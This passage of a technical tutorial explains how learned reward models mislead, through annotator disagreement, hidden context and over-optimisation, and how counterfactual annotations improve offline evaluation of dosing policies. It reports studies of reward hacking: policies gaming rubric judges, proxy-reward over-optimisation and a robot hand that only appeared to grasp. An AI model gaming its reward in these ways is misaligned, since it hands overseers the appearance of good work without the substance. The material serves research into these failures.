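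In these systems, the judge is usually a machine, which is known as *AI feedback*. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models score each response on every criterion, and a smaller model learns to reproduce the median score. However, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the policy learns to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, which may differ from giving good responses.

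Human comparisons are still used, but they may come in before policy training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to judge two responses by it. Both models receive reward when the verdict matches a recorded preference. The system thus learns from the comparisons what to look for in a response, and the policy never trains on them directly.

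Papers like these show which methods are available, but not how much weight a particular company gives to human comparisons in the models it releases. That weight probably differs between tasks. Potassium dosing is partly checkable, because a blood test shows whether the level is in range, but only for the dose the patient received.

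## When does a learned reward mislead?

A learned reward can be wrong because the judges' answers were unreliable or because the model learned the wrong thing from good answers. Training a policy on the reward can also turn small errors into large ones. These problems have different remedies. For instance, collecting more answers helps when judges are careless, but not when they want different things.

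### Judges who contradict themselves and each other

People often don't give the same answer twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot replies and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74 per cent when they had first called a reply "much better" and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the clear preferences, which makes the test less noisy but leaves out the close calls.

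People also disagree with one another. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 samples, compared with 60 to 75 per cent in other datasets. Language models agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time, though they may share the same mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 pairs of replies in which three to five people scored each reply. In 24 per cent of the pairs, people disagreed about which reply was better, even leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

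Ratings are even less consistent than comparisons. In a study of aesthetic judgement, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the correlation between each annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. One annotator gave the lowest or highest rating 10 per cent of the time, and another 81 per cent.

Random inconsistency is fairly harmless, because it shrinks the gaps between scores and averages out over many answers. But some inconsistency skews the ratings in a particular direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever came to mind. The most inconsistent annotators in their data on harmfulness had skewed the ratings. Removing them changed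 the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved the mean rating by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes disagreements caused by mistakes in doing the task, vague instructions and differing values. A majority vote treats all three alike, though each needs a different response. A clinician who misreads the units on a chart needs training, and one who takes "better" to mean "safer" needs a clearer question. If two clinicians weigh speed against safety differently, neither has made a mistake, and someone has to decide whose view should count.

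### One score for mixed preferences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the judges' answers but is missing from the model's data, such as who the judge is, what the instructions said or a fact about the patient.

Suppose clinicians have a kidney test result that isn't in the model's input. A 20 mEq dose of potassium brings the level into range 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the patient's kidneys are healthy. For the 80 per cent of patients with healthy kidneys, 40 mEq succeeds 95 per cent of the time, but for the rest it succeeds only 20 per cent of the time. Clinicians who always pick the better dose prefer 40 mEq for four patients in five, so the model scores it 1.386 higher. But giving every patient 40 mEq would bring only 80 per cent into range, compared with 90 per cent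 on 20 mEq. The model scores 40 mEq higher because the comparisons record how many patients do better on each dose, but not by how much.

With more than two options, the result depends on which options people compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if judges compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their *Borda count*, a quantity from voting theory. An option's Borda count is its average probability of winning a comparison:

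$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}P(a\succ b),$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of options, and an option has an even chance against itself. In the following invented example, a hidden fact divides the cases into two groups.

| | 20 mEq | 10 mEq | 0 mEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in 60% of cases | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Reward in 40% of cases | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average reward | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
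| Average chance of beating another dose | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The 20 mEq dose has the highest average reward and beats each of the other doses 60 per cent of the time. The model still ranks 10 mEq first, because 10 mEq always beats 0 mEq. If the comparisons had left out 0 mEq, the model would have ranked 20 mEq first.

The rule also gives judges a reason to lie. If the two groups were clinicians, the larger group could put 20 mEq in first place by falsely claiming to prefer 0 mEq over 10 mEq.

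Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the average rewards from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. But the recovered order is correct if the hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every option, as when judges are merely careless.

They tested the problem on chatbot data from Anthropic, in which half the comparisons ask which reply is more helpful and half ask which is less harmful. The hidden context is which of these instructions the annotator was given. They trained reward models on each half and on both halves combined, then used them to score pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher for 52 per cent of the prompts, compared with 4 per cent for the model trained on harmlessness and 25 per cent for the combined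 model.

To address this, they predict a distribution of scores for each reply and judge the reply by a score near the bottom. In one version, this reduced the jailbreak figure from 32 to 13 per cent, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. They didn't train a chatbot on these scores, so the experiment shows only which replies the reward models score higher.

### Features that accompany good answers

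Even if the judges are always right, their answers fit more than one explanation. Suppose informative replies tend to be long. A reward model may then learn to score length, which works well until a policy starts writing longer replies that contain no more information. Similarly, attentive medical teams might order more blood tests and also choose better doses. A model fitted to comparisons of their patients' charts could reward the tests. Kaufmann and colleagues call such features *spurious correlations*. Accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't reveal them, because those pairs contain the same correlations.

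In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test of how well reward models generalise. They used a large existing reward model in place of a human judge and trained five smaller models that differed only in where their training pairs came from. One model was trained only on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, another only on pairs from the language model that they planned to train with the reward, and the other three on mixtures of the two.

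| Training pairs | Accuracy on public pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own replies |
|---|---|---|
| All from the public dataset | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| All from the policy | 63.0% | 66.0% |

The model trained on public pairs does well on the usual test but little better than chance on the replies it will have to score. Unfamiliar data accounts for only about 7 of the 17.5 percentage points by which its accuracy drops. Even the model trained on the policy's replies ranked only 66 per cent of them correctly, probably because they are similar to one another. The experiment doesn't show which features misled the model.

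*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied response length in methods such as direct preference optimisation and found that smaller models relied on it more. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't stop performance from eventually falling, and might have made the problem worse.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose a program writes 100 replies and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Each score is the reply's true quality plus an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The winning score will be about 3.5 above average, but the winner's true quality only about 1.8 above. The rest is error, because a reply is more likely to win if its error is positive.

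Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If the quality $X$ and the error $Z$ are normally distributed with mean zero, then a reply with score $\hat x$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb E[X\mid \hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Under this formula, true quality always rises somewhat with the score, so it can fall only if something else goes wrong. Gao and colleagues suspect that the main cause is replies unlike any in the training data. If longer replies score higher, the policy will eventually write replies longer than any the judges saw, and the learned rule no longer holds for them. Training raises the probability of whatever scores well, so this can happen without any intention to cheat.

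To measure the effect, they needed far more judgements than people could provide, so they replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of these pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised replies against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n*, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They measured the true result with the gold model.

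The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must be fitted for each method and proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, it peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$ and falls to zero at $d=5$. Gao's group chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

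Larger proxies were more reliable under optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more. The previous section's penalty for drifting from the starting policy worked no better than stopping training early, although this result may depend on the training settings.

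The gold model also leaves out the judges' mistakes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The rise and fall can occur without a separate reward model. The 2024 study of direct preference optimisation and similar methods found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits the share of comparisons the trained model won, as judged by GPT-4.

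Gao's group found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the gain over the starting policy can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

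$K$ is the allowed divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all replies that could answer a given prompt. The limit on data arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the mean, so $K$ should grow with the logarithm of $M$. A smaller $K$ wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

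They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. $\sqrt{\ln M}$ is only 40 per cent larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and a curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so the data hardly distinguish the two, though they rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. The pattern also held when random errors changed a third of the labels. However, the tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of existing replies, with no human judges or policy training.

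*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) argues that not every error in the reward does harm. In the simplest policy gradient method, the push on each option is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose the best dose has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre dose has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average is −0.44, so the push is 0.014 for the best dose and 0.372 for the mediocre one. The policy concentrates on the mediocre dose and may stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre dose −1 as well, only the best dose gets a positive push, and the policy reaches the best dose sooner.

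Underrating a bad reply is usually harmless, and so is misjudging a reply that the policy almost never gives. The proofs cover a simplified policy and a single prompt, but they explain why counting a reward model's errors is a poor way to predict how it will perform in training.

The available mitigations are partial. Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that averaging several reward models or scoring pessimistically reduces over-optimisation. Collecting fresh comparisons during training, as in the online loop, should also help. Gao's group calculated that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model in each, adds $\beta d\ln k$ to the final gold score. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which the group didn't test.

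### How reward models are tested

The standard tests measure how often a reward model picks the right reply. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five areas, each prompt has one good reply and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The sixth, "ties", has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another. The table shows some of the 2025 scores, which predate the current generation of language models.

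| Model | Average | Safety | Focus | Factuality | Ties | Maths | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 84.1 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 |

The first is a dedicated reward model, and the other two are general language models acting as judges. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, tests newer judges on it but leaves out the ties.

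A high benchmark score predicts success in best-of-n sampling but not in reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the best of 16 replies. When they used 17 reward models to train policies, very low scores went with poor results, but models scoring from 50 to 68 produced about equally good policies. Some top-scoring models failed because they came from a different base model than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training.

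One reason is that accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which affects how fast a policy learns. If the gap between the previous section's two doses were 0.014 instead of 1.386, the first step of training would raise the probability of the better one from 0.5 to 0.502 rather than 0.67. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't help if most of the reward model's range separates replies that the policy never writes.

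Razin and colleagues define *reward variance* as the variance of the reward model's scores across replies that the policy is likely to give. They proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so it doubles when the variance is eight times smaller. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no single reward model is best for every policy.

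To test this, the researchers squeezed the true scores together without changing their order. The resulting reward model had perfect accuracy but low variance, and it trained a language model more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first few passes through the data, one of the imperfect models worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy, but these correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the one built to separate the two properties. Accuracy mattered more as training continued, because with imperfect models the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

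Shang's group tried to improve the accuracy measure by ignoring errors that probably do no harm. For example, if every rejected reply scores below the policy's current average, the revised measure doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error. Across 13 reward models and four language models, the revised measure usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. At present, the only dependable test seems to be training the policy and having someone else judge the result.

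### Scoring a policy and training one

A hospital that uses a reward model only to score a dosing rule is in a better position, because the rule doesn't respond to the score. If $e(s,a)$ is the model's error for dose $a$ and patient $s$, the error in the estimated value of policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,e(s,a)\Big].$$

Suppose all four potassium doses have a true expected reward of 0.8 for every patient, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. If someone chooses a policy without looking at the model's scores, the errors largely cancel over 1,622 patients, and the estimate of the policy's average reward is typically off by only 0.0025. With the same model, a policy that gives each patient the highest-scoring dose has an estimated average reward of 0.90 but a true one of 0.80, because it picks out the doses that the model overrates.

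Choosing among finished rules by their scores also favours overrated ones. With 20 equally good rules and independent errors, the top-scoring rule would be overrated by only about 0.005. But errors that affect every patient don't cancel. If the model overrates 40 mEq by 0.1 for everyone, a rule that gives it to 30 per cent of patients is overrated by 0.03. A hospital comparing rules would lean towards those that use 40 mEq most. A policy trained on the scores would give it to every patient unless another dose was at least 0.1 better for them.

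The two uses also need different tests. Razin's squeezed reward model would pick the best dose every time, but a hospital comparing dosing rules also needs the gaps between scores to be the right size. If the hospital uses the scores to choose a rule, it should check that rule against judgements that weren't used to fit the model. This would expose a rule that won by chance, but if the clinicians overrate 40 mEq, their new judgements will contain the same error.

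## How do counterfactual annotations help offline evaluation?

The surest way to measure the value of a new dosing rule is to treat patients by it and average their rewards, but few hospitals would do this with a rule that nobody has checked. Researchers therefore usually start with the records of past patients. *ABC'S of AI* describes a 2025 study of when to give vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, to patients in septic shock. Using records of more than 14,000 patients, the researchers projected that a learned policy would have cut the odds of death by 19 per cent.

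Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, places offline estimates of a policy's performance on the third of six rungs, below stress tests, prospective studies and monitoring after launch. These estimates can rule out poor policies before any patient is exposed to them, but they can't show whether clinicians would follow the advice or how it would change their work.

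Even the estimate is hard to get, because each record shows the outcome of only one dose. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem on websites, which record whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement displayed but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. The two standard approaches are importance sampling, which reweights the recorded rewards, and the direct method, which predicts the missing ones.

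### Importance sampling

Importance sampling changes how much each record counts:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i\,r_i,\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_e(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

Here $\pi_e$ is the evaluation policy and $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. The ratio $\rho_i$ is above 1 for doses the new rule gives more often than the clinicians did, and below 1 for doses it gives less often.

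The new rule gives one kind of patient 20 mEq of potassium with probability 0.7 and 40 mEq with probability 0.3. The expected rewards for these doses are 0.95 and 0.85, so the rule's value is 0.92. Suppose the clinicians gave 20 mEq to 90 of 100 such patients and 40 mEq to the other 10. Each of the 90 then counts 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 times, and each of the 10 counts 0.3/0.1 = 3 times. If each group's average reward equals its expected reward, the weighted rewards total 66.5 + 25.5 = 92. Dividing by 100 patients gives 0.92, the correct value.

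Now suppose the clinicians give 40 mEq only once in 100 times, so each patient who receives it counts 30 times. The estimate is still 0.92 if exactly one patient in the hundred received 40 mEq. But it is 0.67 if none did and 1.17 if two did, although no reward can exceed 1. The method is right on average, but any one estimate may be far off.

*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the ratios instead of $N$. This keeps the estimate within the possible range, at the cost of some bias in small samples. The result still depends heavily on a few patients. The *effective sample size* measures this dependence:

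$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\rho_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\rho_i^2}.$$

If one patient counts 30 times and 99 count 0.71 times, the 100 records are worth about 10.5 equally weighted ones.

The effective sample size can be much smaller with real records. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drugs to prevent blood clots in 44,894 stroke patients. The effective sample size was 0.21 per cent of that number, or about 94 patients, so Rhee ruled out importance sampling.

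### The direct method

The direct method fits a regression $\hat R(s,a)$ to the logged rewards and uses it to predict the reward of every dose, including those that a patient didn't get:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a}\pi_e(a\mid s_i)\,\hat R(s_i,a).$$

This estimate is steadier because no patient counts 30 times, but its accuracy depends on the regression. Suppose the records show average rewards of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 for 0, 10 and 20 mEq, and hardly any patients received 40. A straight line through these points predicts 1.15 for 40 mEq, when the true average is 0.85. The estimated value of the new rule is then 1.01, which is too high. Dudík and colleagues add that the regression is usually fitted without regard to the policy under evaluation, so it may be most accurate for doses that the new rule rarely gives.

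The two methods can disagree about which policy is better. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* compares a learned policy for dosing a sedative with clinicians' dosing. A multi-step version of the direct method gave the learned policy the higher estimate, 0.390 against −0.051. Weighted importance sampling gave the clinicians the higher estimate, 0.283 against −0.475, but its effective sample size was 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions, and the 95 per cent interval for the learned policy ran from −3.197 to 1.222. *Doubly robust* estimators, which a later section covers, combine the two methods.

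Agreement between methods wouldn't settle the matter either, because both assume that the state includes everything that affected both the clinicians' choice and the outcome. Sicker patients often get different treatment for reasons only partly in the record. The choice of reward can add to the problem. In Rhee's registry, a learned policy seemed to beat the physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) on a reward based mainly on disability after three months, but that reward partly measured how ill the patients had been on arrival. When Rhee subtracted what a model could predict from their condition at admission, the advantage shrank to 0.0025 (p = 0.29).

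### Actions missing from the records

Importance sampling requires *support*, which means that the behaviour policy must have some chance of taking each action that the evaluation policy may take in that state. In symbols, $\pi_b(a\mid s)>0$ whenever $\pi_e(a\mid s)>0$.

If the clinicians never gave 40 mEq to these patients, every record has a ratio of 0.7 and the estimate settles at 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. It is too low by 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255, and a million more records won't change that. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the general formula for the bias:

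$$\text{Bias}=-\,\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_b(a\mid s)=0}\pi_e(a\mid s)\,\bar R(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\bar R(s,a)$ is the expected reward. In effect, importance sampling gives every unrecorded action a reward of zero.

Importance sampling in effect counts unrecorded actions as zero, which is the best possible score when rewards are penalties. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 0, and a policy takes unrecorded actions worth −1 in 60 per cent of cases. The remaining cases lower its average reward by another 0.1, so its true value is −0.7. Importance sampling estimates it at −0.1, the same as a policy that really is worth −0.1.

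The direct method still produces an estimate for actions without support in the data, but that estimate is an extrapolation. Mandyam and colleagues say that if a hospital has never prescribed a newly developed drug, no offline method can reliably evaluate a policy that recommends it. Sachdeva and colleagues studied remedies for learning a policy without full support, such as forbidding unrecorded actions or limiting how often the policy may take them. A hospital that wants to know whether 40 mEq would help can't use either remedy, so it needs information from another source.

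### A correct annotation can spoil the estimate

Clinicians can provide counterfactual annotations, an approach that Tang and Wiens call *semi-offline* evaluation. They don't need to see the new policy, which leaves less room for confirmation bias than asking them whether its recommendations look sensible. Because clinicians' time is expensive, Tang and Wiens recommend this step only for policies that have passed all checks on old records.

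Tang and Wiens use a small example to show why even a correct counterfactual annotation can make an evaluation wrong if it is simply added to the records as if it were another patient.

There are two equally common states and two actions, up and down. Either action earns 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, so every policy has a value of 0.5. The behaviour policy always chose up, and the data consist of one record from each state. The new policy chooses down in the first state and up in the second. Because the records lack the action "down", importance sampling estimates the new policy's value as 0. An annotator correctly reports that down would have earned 1 in the first state.

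| | Reward | Probability under the new policy | Share in the enlarged data for that state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state, up (record) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First state, down (annotation) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Second state, up (record) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Treating these as three ordinary records gives

$$\frac{0\times 1+2\times 1+1\times 0}{3}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

The annotation was right, but it made the first state appear twice as common as the second. Hospital clinicians might similarly annotate more of the easy cases, which would make the new rule seem better because the patients seemed healthier than they were.

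The remedy is to split each record's weight between the record itself and its annotations. If the first record's weight is split evenly with its annotation, its contribution is 0.5 × 0 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1. The second record has no annotation, so its weight is not split and it contributes 0. The average over the two records is then 0.5, which is the correct value. Any other split works as long as the annotation gets some weight. If the annotation's weight is 0.2, for example, its ratio becomes 1/0.2 = 5, and the product is still 1.

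### The C-IS estimator

For a record with state $s$, action $a$ and reward $r$, let $g^{\tilde a}$ be the annotation for an untried action $\tilde a$. The user chooses a weight $w^a$ for the observed reward and a weight $w^{\tilde a}$ for each annotation. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1 in each record, and a missing annotation gets weight 0.

The ratios also have to change, because the data now contain information about actions that the clinicians didn't take. Tang and Wiens define the *augmented behaviour policy* as

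$$\pi_{b^+}(a\mid s)=\sum_{a'}\bar W(a\mid s,a')\,\pi_b(a'\mid s),$$

where $\bar W(a\mid s,a')$ is the average weight on action $a$ in records where the clinicians took $a'$. It is the share of the total weight in state $s$ that falls on action $a$, whether from observed rewards or from annotations. Their estimator, *counterfactual-augmented importance sampling* or C-IS, gives each record the value

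$$\hat v_{\text{C-IS}}=w^{a}\rho^{a}r+\sum_{\tilde a\neq a}w^{\tilde a}\rho^{\tilde a}g^{\tilde a},\qquad \rho^{\tilde a}=\frac{\pi_e(\tilde a\mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(\tilde a\mid s)},$$

with $\rho^a$ defined in the same way, and averages over the records. Mandyam and colleagues call this estimator IS+.

The formula becomes much simpler when every untried action has an annotation and all the weights are equal. With $k$ actions, each weight is $1/k$ and so is $\pi_{b^+}$, so they cancel:

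$$\hat v_{\text{C*-IS}}=\pi_e(a\mid s)\,r+\sum_{\tilde a\neq a}\pi_e(\tilde a\mid s)\,g^{\tilde a}.$$

This is the definition of the policy's expected reward, with annotations in place of unobserved rewards. If a patient received 20 mEq, which gave a reward of 0.95, and a clinician says that 40 mEq would have given 0.85, the new rule's estimated value for this patient is again 0.92.

The behaviour policy no longer appears in the formula, so the hospital doesn't have to estimate how likely its clinicians were to give each dose. In principle, hidden reasons for the clinicians' choices don't matter either, as long as the annotations are right for each individual patient and not just on average for patients with the same recorded features. An annotator who sees only the chart would find it hard to be that accurate.

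Annotations for doses that the new rule never gives are multiplied by zero. A rule that gives a single dose to each patient therefore needs at most one annotation for each of the 1,622 potassium patients, instead of the full 4,866. But asking only about those doses would reveal the rule to the clinicians, and their answers would be less useful for evaluating the next rule.

### When C-IS is unbiased and more precise

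C-IS is unbiased in a one-step problem under two conditions:

1. The annotations are right on average: $\mathbb E[g^{\tilde a}]=\bar R(s,\tilde a)$ for every state and action.
2. Every action that the evaluation policy may take has support in the records or the annotations: $\pi_{b^+}(a\mid s)>0$ whenever $\pi_e(a\mid s)>0$.

The second condition is weaker than ordinary support because annotations can cover actions the clinicians never took. If some actions remain uncovered, the bias has the same form as before but includes only those actions. When no reward is negative, a single accurate annotation of an unrecorded action makes the bias smaller than that of importance sampling, provided the new policy uses that action and its expected reward is positive. The first condition is harder to meet, and a later section covers what happens when it fails.

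Even when the records already have full support, annotations can make the estimate more precise. Let $\sigma^2(s,a)$ be the variance of the reward, and $V^{\pi_e}(s)$ the new policy's expected reward in state $s$. The variance of importance sampling, per record, is

$$\mathbb V_s\big[V^{\pi_e}(s)\big]+\mathbb E_s\,\mathbb V_{a\sim\pi_b}\big[\rho\,\bar R(s,a)\big]+\mathbb E_s\sum_a\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)^2}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}\,\sigma^2(s,a).$$

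With equal weights and complete annotations that are right on average and vary as much as the rewards do, it becomes

$$\mathbb V_s\big[V^{\pi_e}(s)\big]+\mathbb E_s\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s)^2\,\sigma^2(s,a).$$

The middle term, which came from randomness in the dose each patient received, has disappeared. The last term no longer has $\pi_b$ in the denominator, so rare doses don't inflate it. The variance therefore can't be larger than before.

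For the potassium rule, suppose the clinicians gave 20 mEq nine times in ten and rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 for both doses. Importance sampling then has a variance of 0.310 per record, and C-IS with equal weights has a variance of 0.0058, about 53 times less. This calculation assumes the annotations are independent. If one clinician made the same mistake on every chart, adding more charts wouldn't average it out.

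Tang and Wiens checked the theory on small simulated problems. In one, "down" in the first state earned 2 on average, every other choice earned 1, and the new policy always chose down in the first state. When the records contained only "up", the importance sampling estimate was too low by 1, adding the annotations as new records gave an estimate that was too high by 0.2, and C-IS with equal weights had no bias. When up and down appeared equally often in the first state's records, importance sampling was also unbiased, but its standard deviation per record was 1.6, compared with 0.7 for C-IS.

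The guarantee holds only for equal weights. Some unequal weights gave C-IS a larger variance than importance sampling, and the best choice depended on the rewards and policies in each problem. Equal weights were rarely the best, but in these tests they always gave a lower variance than importance sampling when the records had full support.

### Several steps

In longer treatments, importance sampling multiplies the ratios of successive steps:

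$$\hat v_{\text{PDIS}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_t\,\gamma^{t-1}r_t.$$

This is *per-decision importance sampling*, or PDIS. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) compares such methods to picking out the recorded courses of treatment that happen to match the new policy. If clinicians have a 70 per cent chance of following a fixed rule at each of ten steps, only 2.8 per cent of courses match the rule throughout, and the final reward of each of those is multiplied by about 35. The paper finds importance-sampling methods, including doubly robust versions, unreliable for evaluating sepsis treatment.

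The multi-step version of C-IS, called C-PDIS, works backwards from the last step. With equal weights, the estimate from step $t$ onwards is

$$\hat v_t=\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(r_t+\gamma\,\hat v_{t+1}\big)+\sum_{\tilde a\neq a_t}\pi_e(\tilde a\mid s_t)\,g_t^{\tilde a}.$$

Suppose a patient received 20 mEq twice. The first reading was too low and earned 0, and the second was in range and earned 1. The new rule gives 20 or 40 mEq with equal probability the first time and always 20 the second time. A clinician says that starting with 40 mEq would have earned a total of 1.6 over the two readings. With $\gamma=1$, the estimate is 1 at the second step and 0.5 × (0 + 1) + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.3 for the whole course.

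C-PDIS is unbiased if two conditions hold. Each annotation must equal, on average, $Q^{\pi_e}$, the expected return from taking the annotated action and then following the evaluation policy for the remaining steps. The records and annotations together must also cover every action the evaluation policy might take at each step. But a clinician may have to estimate these values without ever having seen the evaluation policy in use, and each new policy needs its own annotations.

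Clinicians more naturally assume that colleagues will continue to treat patients as usual. The annotation then estimates $Q^{\pi_b}$, the action value under current practice. Suppose colleagues tend to follow a 40 mEq dose with another large dose that overshoots the range, so the clinician answers 1.2 instead of 1.6. The estimate for the course then falls from 1.3 to 1.1.

To correct this, Tang and Wiens build an approximate model of rewards and transitions from the records. They use it to calculate action values under both policies, and subtract the difference:

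$$\hat g=g-\big(\hat Q^{\pi_b}-\hat Q^{\pi_e}\big).$$

If the model estimates the total after 40 mEq as 1.1 under current practice and 1.5 under the new rule, the annotation of 1.2 becomes 1.2 − (1.1 − 1.5) = 1.6. Both estimates are 0.1 too low, but the error cancels in the subtraction. The correction works only for actions that occur in the records. If nobody gave 40 mEq in that state, Tang and Wiens leave the annotation uncorrected, so the correction is unavailable where annotations are needed most.

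### Filling in missing annotations

Covering every counterfactual action takes $(k-1)NT$ annotations for $k$ actions, $N$ trajectories and $T$ steps. A hospital will rarely collect them all, and when some records have no annotations, equal weights are impossible because those records have to keep their full weight.

Missing annotations can also add variance. Suppose all 100 patients in a group received 20 mEq, and clinicians annotate 40 mEq for each with probability 0.5. An annotated record splits its weight equally between the two doses, so 40 mEq has an average weight of 0.25. When we evaluate a rule that always gives 40 mEq, each annotation therefore has a ratio of 1 / 0.25 = 4 and contributes 0.5 × 4 × 0.85 = 1.7, while each record without an annotation contributes 0. The estimate is the average contribution, so it is correct (0.85) if exactly 50 patients have annotations, but 1.02 if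 60 do.

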